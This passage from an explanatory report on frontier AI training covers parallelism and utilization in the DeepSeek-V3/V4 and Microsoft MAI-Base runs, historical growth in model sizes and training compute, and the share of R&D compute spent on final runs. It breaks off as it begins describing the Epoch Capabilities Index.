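The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several ways to keep communication between GPUs from slowing training. The team spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers but limited each token to at most four of those servers. A token's data crosses the network once per server, and fast links within the server then pass it to the right GPUs. A token that uses eight experts therefore needs at most four trips across the network instead of eight. The team also reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processing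 units for communication and used a 16-stage pipeline that ran the forward pass of one micro-batch alongside the backward pass of another. They saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid tensor parallelism.

V3 reached the same average rate per chip as Llama 3, though MoE models are usually harder to run efficiently. But DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak rate is twice as high. V3's rate was 35% of the 16-bit peak, but only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek also reports that no sudden rise in loss ever forced it to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

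The best-known figure in the DeepSeek-V3 report is the training cost of $5.576 million. It assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour for the 2.788 million GPU-hours used in pre-training and the shorter phases after it. DeepSeek notes that this excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of training the separate reasoning model that produced some of V3's later training data. The figure is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final run once the method is known, but it is much lower than what DeepSeek spent to develop the model.

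*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes two successors to V3. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek removed the limit on how many servers each token could be sent to and redesigned the parallelism to keep training efficient. A single GPU program now handles an MoE layer's communication, arithmetic and memory traffic at the same time.

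V4 also needed a different form of ZeRO because DeepSeek replaced Adam with an optimizer called Muon. ZeRO can split Adam's data anywhere because Adam treats each parameter separately, but Muon computes each update from a whole gradient matrix and needs the pieces of that matrix in one place.

### MAI-Base-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of a recent training run, that of MAI-Base-1, the base model that Microsoft later trained to reason. MAI-Base-1 is close in size to the trillion-parameter MoE example that would have taken five years to train on 1,024 V100s. Microsoft trained it in about three weeks on 8,192 GB200s.

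Each rack contributes 64 GPUs, each holding eight of the 512 experts in every MoE layer. Training is data-parallel across racks, using ZeRO stage 2. A batch has 134 million tokens, so each GPU processes one text of 16,384 tokens per step. With one text per GPU, a pipeline would have been a poor choice, because eight stages would have had only eight texts to work on and would have been idle almost half the time.

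Stage 2 keeps all the 16-bit parameters a GPU needs in its memory throughout a step. In this run, those were all the parameters outside the experts and 1/64 of those inside them. A token also uses 1/64 of the experts, so each GPU held about as many parameters as a token uses, roughly 35 billion, or 70 GB. Activations took up most of the remaining memory, so Microsoft's engineers began with stage 3, which frees the parameters after use. Having to gather parameters more often slowed the backward pass, so they went back to stage 2 and moved some activations to CPU memory. Together with other improvements, this raised utilization from 18% to 20%.

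Microsoft AI reports similar before-and-after figures for earlier versions of the model. For the first one trained on GB200s, better network software made training 1.10 times as fast, a new attention routine 1.06 times, and less recomputation and a faster routine for sorting tokens 1.03 times each. Together, these gains raised utilization from 18% to 22%. A later version had 512 experts per layer instead of 192, and utilization fell to 16% before further work brought it back up to 20%. Microsoft accepted the lower utilization because the changes to the model more than made up for it. By its estimate, the first GB200 version needs 1.69 times as much arithmetic as the final design to reach the same loss. After allowing for the difference in utilization, it needs about 1.5 times as much GPU time.

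These comparisons are the closest thing to controlled experiments in any of the reports. They also show that the amount of arithmetic alone can be a misleading way to compare designs. Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 alternates between dense and MoE layers. In smaller test runs, a design with MoE in every layer was almost as good for the same amount of arithmetic, but the alternating design reached the same loss in 73% of the GPU time.

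#### Keeping the run going

Microsoft AI measures lost time with goodput, the ideal duration of a run divided by its actual duration. The pre-training run had 90% goodput and lost 51 hours. Slower training accounted for 18 of those hours, stops for 14, and repeating steps after failures for 6.5. *MAI-1*, an independent reference page on Microsoft's models, infers from these figures that the run took 510 hours and would have taken 459 without the losses.

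Reported utilization fits this estimate. Training on 30 trillion tokens in 459 hours means about 2,200 tokens per second on each GPU, or 4.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by the $6ND$ formula. This is 18.5% of the GB200's 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Microsoft's count also includes attention. Only 13 of the model's 78 layers compare each token with the whole preceding text, and the others compare it with only the previous 512 tokens, so attention adds about 8% to the arithmetic and brings utilization to the 20% that Microsoft reports.

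Three measures kept the losses low:

- **Fast checkpoints.** The GPUs copy their data to CPU memory and go back to training while a separate process writes the copy to storage. The next checkpoint starts as soon as the last one is complete. By rewriting parts of PyTorch's checkpoint software, engineers made saving more than ten times faster.
- **Spare machines.** The racks have 72 GPUs, but the job used only 64 in each, which left room to replace broken ones. Processes on standby can take over from failed ones without the cluster having to set up the job again.
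- **Exact repetition.** Microsoft's software adds numbers in a fixed order, so the same run on the same hardware gives identical results down to the last bit. After a restart, engineers compare the loss of each repeated step with the original value. Any difference points to a fault, including a chip that makes errors without crashing.

Exact repetition slows training somewhat, because Microsoft had to turn off a feature that adds numbers inside the network switches. The 20% utilization figure excludes spare GPUs. Each of the 128 racks had 64 working GPUs, and about a thousand more were in reserve overall. Counting those would lower utilization to about 18%.

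The loss jumped several times early in the run, mostly on computer code, when the router sent too many tokens to a few experts. It recovered each time without Microsoft skipping data or changing the settings.

### MAI-Base-2

Microsoft trained a much larger model between August and September 2026. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion total and 80 billion active parameters, and that pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 GB200s. Microsoft gives the training data as 50 trillion tokens. The compute is therefore

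$$6 \times 8 \times 10^{10} \times 5 \times 10^{13} = 2.4 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

which is almost four times the figure for MAI-Base-1. There are 3.28 million seconds in 38 days, so each GPU averaged

$$\frac{2.4 \times 10^{25}}{16{,}000 \times 3.28 \times 10^{6}} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

If the 16,000 is a rounded 16,384, the rate is about 2% lower.

MAI-Base-2's average throughput was 18% of the chips' 16-bit peak, or 9% of their 8-bit peak. MAI-Base-1 used 8-bit numbers for the forward pass and the input gradients, and 16-bit numbers for the parameter gradients. Two thirds of its matrix arithmetic could therefore run at up to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and one third at up to 2.5 × 10¹⁵, for a combined peak of 3.75 × 10¹⁵. If MAI-Base-2 used the same mixture, it reached about 12% of that combined peak.

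Model states would take up 45 TB at 16 bytes per parameter, or less than 3 GB per GPU if Microsoft shards all of them.

The estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a reasonable figure for the main calculation, but it leaves out a good deal of other work:

- Attention, which added about 8% for MAI-Base-1 and more when the texts were longer.
- Activations that the GPUs computed a second time to save memory, and steps that they repeated after failures.
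- Any later phases on special data or longer texts that the 50 trillion tokens do not cover. For MAI-Base-1, such phases added 3.55 trillion tokens, or 12%.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from rewards. According to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Builds In-House 'Rocket' Training System To Cut Reliance On Rival AI*, Microsoft built its software for this phase to run for weeks or months on thousands of GPUs, and is using it on MAI-Base-2.
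- Test runs and earlier models. Before MAI-Base-1, Microsoft trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens, which alone took about two thirds as much compute.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is also hard to estimate with a formula. For MAI-Thinking-1, the largest job used 4,096 GPUs to generate answers and only 768 to update the model, so most of the hardware was running the model rather than updating it.

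### Benchmark speed and production speed

Completed runs are much slower per chip than the best benchmarks. In the March 2026 tests, Nvidia's software trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,048 TFLOP/s per GPU on 256 GB200s, while MAI-Base-1 trained at about 500 TFLOP/s per GPU on GB200s. Nvidia has since reported 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on the newer GB300, a third more than in its March test of the GB300.

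Microsoft could not necessarily have doubled its speed by changing software, because its router sends uneven numbers of tokens to the experts, while Nvidia's March tests used an even distribution. Microsoft also did a third of the matrix arithmetic at 16 bits and chose exact repeatability over speed. Still, forecasting the length of a real run from a vendor's record would be a mistake. Reflection's 18% for Beam is much closer to Microsoft's results, even with a slightly lower figure for the chip's peak.

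The share of productive time is harder to compare. Meta reports more than 90%, Microsoft 90% and Reflection 77%. But Microsoft counts slow training as lost time, and Reflection's figure includes time when it used the cluster for something else. Only Meta published a count of failures by cause, so the extrapolation to 100,000 GPUs relies on data from one cluster of chips from 2022.

### What developers choose to publish

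These runs are strong evidence that the methods work together at this scale. The models exist, and anyone can download Llama 3 and both DeepSeek generations and count their parameters. Outsiders cannot directly check the number of chips, the duration or the failures. They can check whether the reported figures agree with one another, which limits how far the figures could be wrong. Microsoft's figures for tokens, hours and utilization do agree, but all three come from Microsoft.

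It is much harder to tell which technique made a run succeed, because developers don't train a frontier model a second time without expert parallelism or fast checkpoints to compare the results. DeepSeek-V3 and MAI-Base-1 differ in chips, network, number formats, batch size and architecture, so the difference in their utilization is weak evidence about the effect of any one of these factors.

Comparisons of model quality need even more caution. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's claim that pre-training MAI-Base-2 was 4 to 12 times as FLOP-efficient as pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In Microsoft's own tests a few months earlier, V4-Pro, which was trained with about 1.6 times the compute, had a lower loss than MAI-Base-1 on all four sets of private texts. Microsoft chose private texts so that no model could have seen them in training, but this also prevents others from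 repeating the test. The wide range of 4 to 12 suggests that the result depends heavily on which texts Microsoft uses. Exame notes that the favourable results for MAI-Base-2 come from internal tests against open-weight models, so they don't show how it compares with the best closed models.

Even open developers omit some details of their training runs. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 gives the parameter count, the 15.5 trillion training tokens, the type of chip and the parallel layout, which works on any multiple of 32 servers. It omits how many servers Moonshot used and for how long, so training compute can be estimated only with the $6ND$ formula, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

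Developers also publish far more about successes than about failures. One exception is the engineers' logbook that Meta released for OPT-175B, its 2022 copy of GPT-3 for researchers. Over two months of training on 992 A100s, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 servers. It also changed the learning rate by hand several times to stop the loss from diverging. A company that abandoned a run after such trouble would have little reason to report it.

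The developers of the most capable models publish the least about how they trained them. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. For most of the largest runs since then, outsiders have had to estimate the compute from chip purchases, data centres and the performance of the finished models.

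## How model sizes and training compute have grown

Developers' reports describe a few training runs in detail. Historical databases cover hundreds of models but usually record only each model's release date, number of parameters and estimated training compute. These numbers show how fast models have grown, and the timing of that growth gives some hints about whether training software determined its rate.

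### Parameter counts up to 2022

In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues collected the parameter counts of 238 notable models from the 1950s to 2022. A model qualified if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, it had clear historical importance, it set a benchmark record, or a company used it in an important product. Four fifths of the models date from after 2010, so the early trend is based on few data points.

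Language models grew by seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million, between 1950 and 2018. They grew by another five in the next four years. Vision models grew by seven over the whole period. For all types of model together, the fitted growth rates were:

| Period and group | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time | Variation the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2018 | 109 | 1.3 times | 39 months | 62% |
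| 2018–2022, all | 129 | 8 times | 4 months | 31% |
| 2018–2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 3 times | 8 months | 25% |
| 2018–2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | No clear trend | – | 0% |

The eightfold growth after 2018 comes from fitting one line through two separate groups of models. Models below 20 billion parameters tripled in size each year, while those above 70 billion did not grow on average. Much of the acceleration therefore came from the sudden arrival of very large models rather than from steady growth. The figure of five orders of magnitude also compares a point on a trend line with the largest models, since it runs from 30 million parameters, roughly where the older trend line ended, to 2 trillion, the size of the largest models.

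Those largest models were early MoE designs. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, but Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 8.2 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's.

### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

The dataset contains many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and a good number with more than 70 billion, but almost none in between. Derek Jones, a software researcher, had noticed this gap earlier, and Villalobos and colleagues tested whether it could have arisen by chance. They simulated 10,000 histories in which model sizes followed an exponential trend with random variation, and measured the widest gap in each. They estimated the chance of a gap as wide as the real one at about one in 100,000.

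That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Ten thousand simulations cannot directly measure a probability of one in 100,000, and the simulations treated language, vision and game-playing models as a single population. For the 71 language models alone, the probability was 2%. The dataset also included only the largest model from each paper, which made the gap emptier by excluding a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM and a 39-billion-parameter version of the Korean model HyperCLOVA. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was left out because it did not meet the criteria for notable models. There was probably a real gap among the largest models from each paper, but not necessarily among all models.

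Villalobos and colleagues favoured two explanations, the first of which concerns parallelism. With Adam and no sharding, one GPU could train a model of 1–2 billion parameters, and a server with 8 or 16 GPUs could train one of about 20 billion. Anything larger had to span several servers, which took a lot of new code and engineering skill. Because this work was needed for any model above that size, a team that had done it would gain more by training a much larger model than by stopping at 30 or 40 billion parameters.

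The second explanation is competition with GPT-3, which was ten times larger than any earlier language model. Teams that wanted to beat it built models at least as large. Those with other aims, such as improving a training method or building a model for Arabic or Japanese, did not need a model that large and stayed below 20 billion parameters.

Neither explanation fully convinced Villalobos and colleagues. Practitioners who answered their questions did not name the parallelism threshold as a major factor in choosing a model's size. Competition does not easily explain why Word2Vec, a 2013 system that was also ten times larger than its predecessors, left no gap. The researchers still thought competition had better support, and they expected the gap to close within a couple of years.

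#### What later models show

The gap did close. Epoch AI's table of notable models includes Meta's LLaMA-65B and the Emirati Falcon-40B from early 2023, the Chinese Yi-34B from late 2023, Apple's MM1-30B from 2024, and 32-billion-parameter models from Alibaba and LG from 2024 and 2025. Several of these were the largest model in their release, so they would have met the earlier study's rule.

LLaMA-65B doesn't fit the parallelism explanation well. At 16 bytes per parameter, its model states take up 1.04 TB, much more than the 640 GB on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. If splitting a model across servers takes a large, fixed amount of engineering work, that work is worthwhile only for models well past the one-server threshold, yet Meta stopped soon after it. But by then sharding libraries let teams spread a model over many servers without rewriting it, which reduced the work. The closing of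 the gap in model sizes is therefore equally consistent with a real threshold that better software removed and with a threshold that never mattered much.

The competition explanation fits the evidence better if it allows for smaller models trained on more text, which could compete with GPT-3 after DeepMind's Chinchilla results in 2022. LLaMA-65B, for example, was about a third the size of GPT-3 but used almost twice as much training compute (5.5 × 10²³ FLOP). Villalobos and colleagues had allowed for this exception. But they had also predicted that smaller notable models would stop competing on the same tasks after a sudden jump in size, and LLaMA-65B is a clear counterexample to that prediction.

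A third explanation is that developers limited the size of their models so that they would run on a single GPU. The study treated this as less likely, but it fits the later sizes well. EleutherAI told the researchers that it had limited its model to 20 billion parameters for this reason. By EleutherAI's rule of thumb for memory, an 80 GB GPU can run a model with about 33 billion parameters, and many later models are close to that limit, with 30 to 34 billion. This evidence is circumstantial, since their developers may have had other reasons, but it suggests that the memory needed to run a model influenced its size at least as much as the memory needed to train it.

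Villalobos and colleagues also predicted in 2022 that dense models beyond 10 trillion parameters would probably need bigger machines or memory outside the GPUs. They based this on Nvidia's speed test of a trillion-parameter model, which used 3,072 GPUs, and on the size of Summit, the world's fourth-ranked supercomputer in mid-2022, which had about 28,000. But Nvidia chose that number of GPUs for speed, not because the model needed their memory. The cluster had about 246 TB of GPU memory, and the model states for a trillion parameters take up only 16 TB.

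### Smaller flagships, then larger MoE models

PaLM, released in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters. For about two years afterwards, many developers' best open models were much smaller. Llama 3-70B, from April 2024, had an eighth of PaLM's parameters but used about three times as much training compute. Falcon-180B and Llama 3 405B were among the exceptions. The sizes of closed models are harder to determine because their developers stopped publishing them, but low prices and high speeds suggest that OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, was smaller than GPT-4.

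Both the Chinchilla results and the cost of serving many users favoured smaller models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also describes growing doubts inside AI companies about scaling. The weak reception of GPT-4.5, a very large model, reinforced those doubts in early 2025.

Total parameter counts then rose again, mostly in MoE models:

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
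|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| MAI-Base-2 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 80 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

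From PaLM to MAI-Base-2, total parameters grew fivefold, active parameters fell by a factor of almost seven, and training compute rose about tenfold. A single curve of "model size" would obscure the fact that total and active parameters moved in opposite directions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about as large as the Switch Transformer was five years earlier but used more than a hundred times as much training compute.

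Some model sizes reported for 2026 are easier to verify than others. Moonshot AI, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have disclosed the sizes of Kimi K3, MAI-Base-2 and Mistral Large 4, respectively. The evidence for the largest sizes is weaker. Press reports say a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has 10 trillion parameters, and executives of Elon Musk's company xAI have claimed 6 and 10 trillion for theirs. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis, which compares models.

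Memory requirements don't rule out the claims of models with 10 trillion parameters. The model states would take up 160 TB, or 1.6 GB per chip on a cluster of 100,000 chips. But the total parameter count is of little use for estimating compute without the number of active parameters.

### Training compute since 2020

Training compute is a better measure of a run's scale than model size, and it has grown more steadily. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year.

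To estimate how fast training compute has grown, researchers plot the logarithm of frontier models' compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. They mainly have to choose which models count as frontier and where the line starts. In its most detailed study, with data up to May 2024, Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by compute when it was released. It then tried other shapes, such as a line with a bend or a jump, and refitted each one to many random resamples of the data to see how much the result varied.

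| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7–4.6 |
| Frontier models | 2010–2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9–5.7 |
| Frontier models after a slowdown | 2018–2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4–12.2 |
| Largest language models after a slowdown | 2020–2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1–7.3 |

Language models grew so fast at first because they started far behind the largest AI training runs, which around 2018 were for game-playing systems. They caught up in about mid-2020, and from then on they could grow only as fast as the frontier. Epoch AI is less sure why growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. It suggests that early experiments had been small for the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Including two of DeepMind's AlphaGo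 systems lowers the post-2018 growth rate to 3.3x per year.

Epoch AI also checked whether the trend could have predicted later models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at four to five times a year gives 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, and 4–8 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra came out at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. But those growth rates come from data that include both models. Data from before GPT-3 would have given rates between three and seven times a year, depending on the group of models, and a much less precise forecast.

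#### The largest known runs

A few large runs from Epoch AI's table show how unevenly the frontier moved:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | – |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 times in 22 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 times in 11 months |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 times in 9 months |
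| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 times in 14 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 times in 5 months |

Training compute grew by a factor of about 1,600 from GPT-3 to xAI's Grok 4, in just over five years. That is a factor of 4.2 per year, at the low end of Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate, though comparing two models is much cruder than fitting a line to many.

The figures for most closed models are rough. When a developer publishes neither the parameter and token counts nor the chips and training time, Epoch AI may infer training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. In tests on models with known compute, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gave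 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how long they reason before answering.

Estimates made this way can't be used to study whether compute improves benchmark scores, because they rely on the assumption that it does. They can also change substantially. Epoch AI once estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later at 2.1 × 10²⁶, more than three times as much. Its database labels each record "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning the estimate might be off by a factor of 3, 10 or 30, respectively.

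Over five years, even large errors have a limited effect on the estimated growth rate. If the figure for Grok 4 were three times too high or too low, annual growth since GPT-3 would be 3.4 or 5.3 times, respectively, instead of 4.2. Over a single year, the same error could hide most of a fivefold increase.

The record is weakest for the most recent period. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4, released fourteen months earlier, as the largest known training run. The published table of notable models ends in September 2025, so it has no estimate for any closed model of 2026. The summary's entry for the largest data centre is out of date, so its entry for the largest training run may be too.

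PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At MAI-Base-2's average rate per GPU, 100,000 GPUs perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and would need four months to match Grok 4. Staying on the fivefold trend since Grok 4 would have required about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, or more than two years at that rate. Either OpenAI got much more computation from each GPU than Microsoft did, or it used many more than 100,000 GPUs, or Astra was below the trend line. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the length of the run and the rate per GPU.

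### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the run.

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Length of run | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

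Because the components multiply, their shares come from logarithms. For the length of the run, the share is

$$\frac{\ln 1.53}{\ln 1.69 + \ln 1.53 + \ln 1.41} \approx 0.33$$

Epoch AI finds slightly slower growth in the length of training runs for language models since 2020, at 1.4 times a year. Run length also can't keep growing indefinitely, because a developer who trains for too long finishes with outdated chips and methods.

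Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training runs grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, and since 2023 a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Together these give a yearly factor of 5.2, close to the growth in compute, though the two rates cover different periods.

#### What is left for utilization

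Changes in utilization explain very little of the growth in training compute. The three trends multiply to 3.65 times a year, less than the 4.17 that Epoch AI measured for compute directly, but Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, because developers often publish one component and not another. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27 times a year, enough to account for all the growth in compute.

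Only 22 models had estimates of utilization. Among these, utilization grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. This would account for about 7% of the growth in compute, but it may account for none. Epoch AI considered the trend too uncertain to include in its breakdown.

If utilization grew 1.1 times a year, it would double in seven years, but published figures for training runs show little sign of that. Nvidia's test of a trillion-parameter model in 2021 reached about 39%, Llama 3 405B reached 38–43% in 2024, and the MoE models Beam and MAI-Base-1 reached 18% and 20% in 2026. The recent decline doesn't mean the software got worse, because newer chips are harder to keep busy and MoE models do less arithmetic for the data they move.

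The accounts also depend on the choice of peak rate. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and training becomes 1.5 times as fast, utilization rises by half relative to the 16-bit peak but falls by a quarter relative to the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. Using the 8-bit peak also makes the chips count as twice as fast. The work needed to train with 8-bit numbers is the same in both cases, but in the second its benefit is counted as better hardware.

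Utilization cannot exceed 100%, and the other components have more room to grow. A run at 20% utilization could gain at most a factor of five from perfect software, which is as much as frontier compute has grown in a single year. Going from 20% to 40% would be a remarkable achievement for a large MoE model, and would match about five months of growth in frontier compute.

### How systems work makes growth possible

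Systems work can be important even when its direct contribution is small, because the breakdown measures what changed, not what would have gone wrong without that work. Suppose a developer moves from 1,000 chips to 10,000 and new software keeps utilization at 40%. Compute per day rises tenfold, and the breakdown attributes all of the increase to the number of chips and none to the software. If utilization would have fallen to 10% with the old software, compute would have risen only 2.5 times, so the new software made a fourfold difference.

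Tensor parallelism across servers was very slow in the first ZeRO tests, and later layouts kept that traffic inside servers. When Meta doubled its cluster to 16,384 GPUs for Llama 3, utilization fell by only two percentage points. In a record of the run, the second 8,192 GPUs appear only as added hardware, although the communication layout helped keep them in use.

Failures similarly limit both how long a run can last and how many chips it can use. Llama 3 405B used more than 16 times as many GPUs as Meta's earlier OPT-175B, yet engineers had to step in far less often. Without faster checkpoints and restarts, buying more chips would have brought diminishing returns.

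The clearest limit is memory. If every 32 GB GPU holds a full copy of the model, the largest trainable model has about 1.2 billion parameters, however many GPUs the cluster has. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one three-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Training it on far more text would soon bring little further improvement, because the part of its loss that depends on model size would remain. So every frontier run has depended on dividing the model across GPUs. Tensor parallelism, pipeline parallelism and sharding can partly replace one another, so no single method was indispensable.

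It is also hard to quantify what a developer would have done with poor software. It might have bought fewer chips, chosen a smaller model, or paid for a faster network. The factor of four in the example is based on the developer doing none of these.

### The share of compute that goes into final runs

Records of training compute usually count only the final run that produced a released model. Developers also spend compute on small experiments, on generating training data, and on models that never come out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of final runs at three companies:

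| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared a year of that spending with the models each company released over a year that began one quarter later, since a company pays for a model before its release. They converted the FLOP of each model into dollars:

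$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak rate} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

By this calculation, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s at 25% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour would take 3.4 million GPU-hours and cost $6.7 million. Denain and Wu assumed utilization of 15–35% for pre-training and prices of $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour, and drew random values from these ranges 50,000 times to see how much the result varied. They assumed much lower utilization for reinforcement learning, but their text gives a range of 5–20% and their appendix gives 1–10%.

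The exact shares are therefore uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes research spending on video. But no plausible assumption makes final runs the majority at any of the three companies.

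These are shares of spending. Final runs' shares of computation are probably higher, because GPUs sit idle more often during experiments, either between jobs or while someone fixes a bug. If final runs reached 30% utilization and everything else 15%, a company that spent 10% of its budget on final runs would do 18% of its FLOP in them.

Denain and Wu also checked whether companies behind the frontier spend less on exploration, as they might if they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

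Because final runs use only a small share of a developer's compute, they can shrink while the developer's total grows. GPT-5 is the best-known example. Epoch AI thinks its final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing it probably took more in total, as OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The small share also means that a routine that speeds up all training by 10% saves OpenAI far more in experiments than in the final run. It lets researchers test more ideas too, but a record of final runs would show hardly any of these benefits.

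### Why timing cannot settle the cause

Nvidia published Megatron-LM in September 2019, and Microsoft published ZeRO a few weeks later. Microsoft's Turing-NLG set a size record with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, and GPT-3, which was ten times larger, followed in May.

But parameter counts began growing faster in mid-2018, more than a year before either system appeared. The change came within about a year of the transformer, which ran well on parallel hardware, and at about the same time as GPT-1, which showed how useful general training on text could be. From 2022 to 2024, many flagship models got smaller even though sharding and parallelism kept improving, which suggests that software did not determine model sizes.

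Other causes of growth in model size changed at the same time as the software. Nvidia's V100 and A100 gave developers faster chips with more memory, Kaplan's scaling laws predicted in early 2020 that larger models would perform better, and investors provided more money. Demand for larger models also led to the software. Microsoft and Nvidia built their libraries because they and their customers already wanted to train models that did not fit on a single chip. The software and the larger models would appear at about the same time whichever led to the other.

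Evidence about how developers chose their models' sizes would be more useful than dates. The practitioners who wrote to Villalobos and colleagues did not rank parallelism highly. Marin's public record is evidence to the contrary, since Dial names utilization in practice as the most important factor in the design of the project's 535-billion-parameter model. But Marin had a fixed cluster of 768 GPUs and a deadline, and a company that can order another 50,000 chips may weigh software differently.

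## What more training compute has added to capability

Developers pay for larger training runs because they expect more capable models. Scaling laws predict how far extra compute will lower the loss, but not which tasks the model will be able to do, so researchers also compare training compute with benchmark scores.

Most of these comparisons are observational. Researchers take already released models, plot each model's score against the logarithm of its training compute, and fit a line. But developers in 2025 had cleaner data, better architectures and better post-training than in 2023, as well as more compute, so a line fitted to models from both years overstates the effect of compute. Comparing models of different sizes from one family avoids much of this problem, since the developer trained them all the same way. Few developers release such families, though, and most of those models are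 well behind the frontier.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark covers many years of progress, because early models score close to zero on hard tests and recent ones close to 100% on easy tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Examiners use a similar method to compare students who took different exams. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

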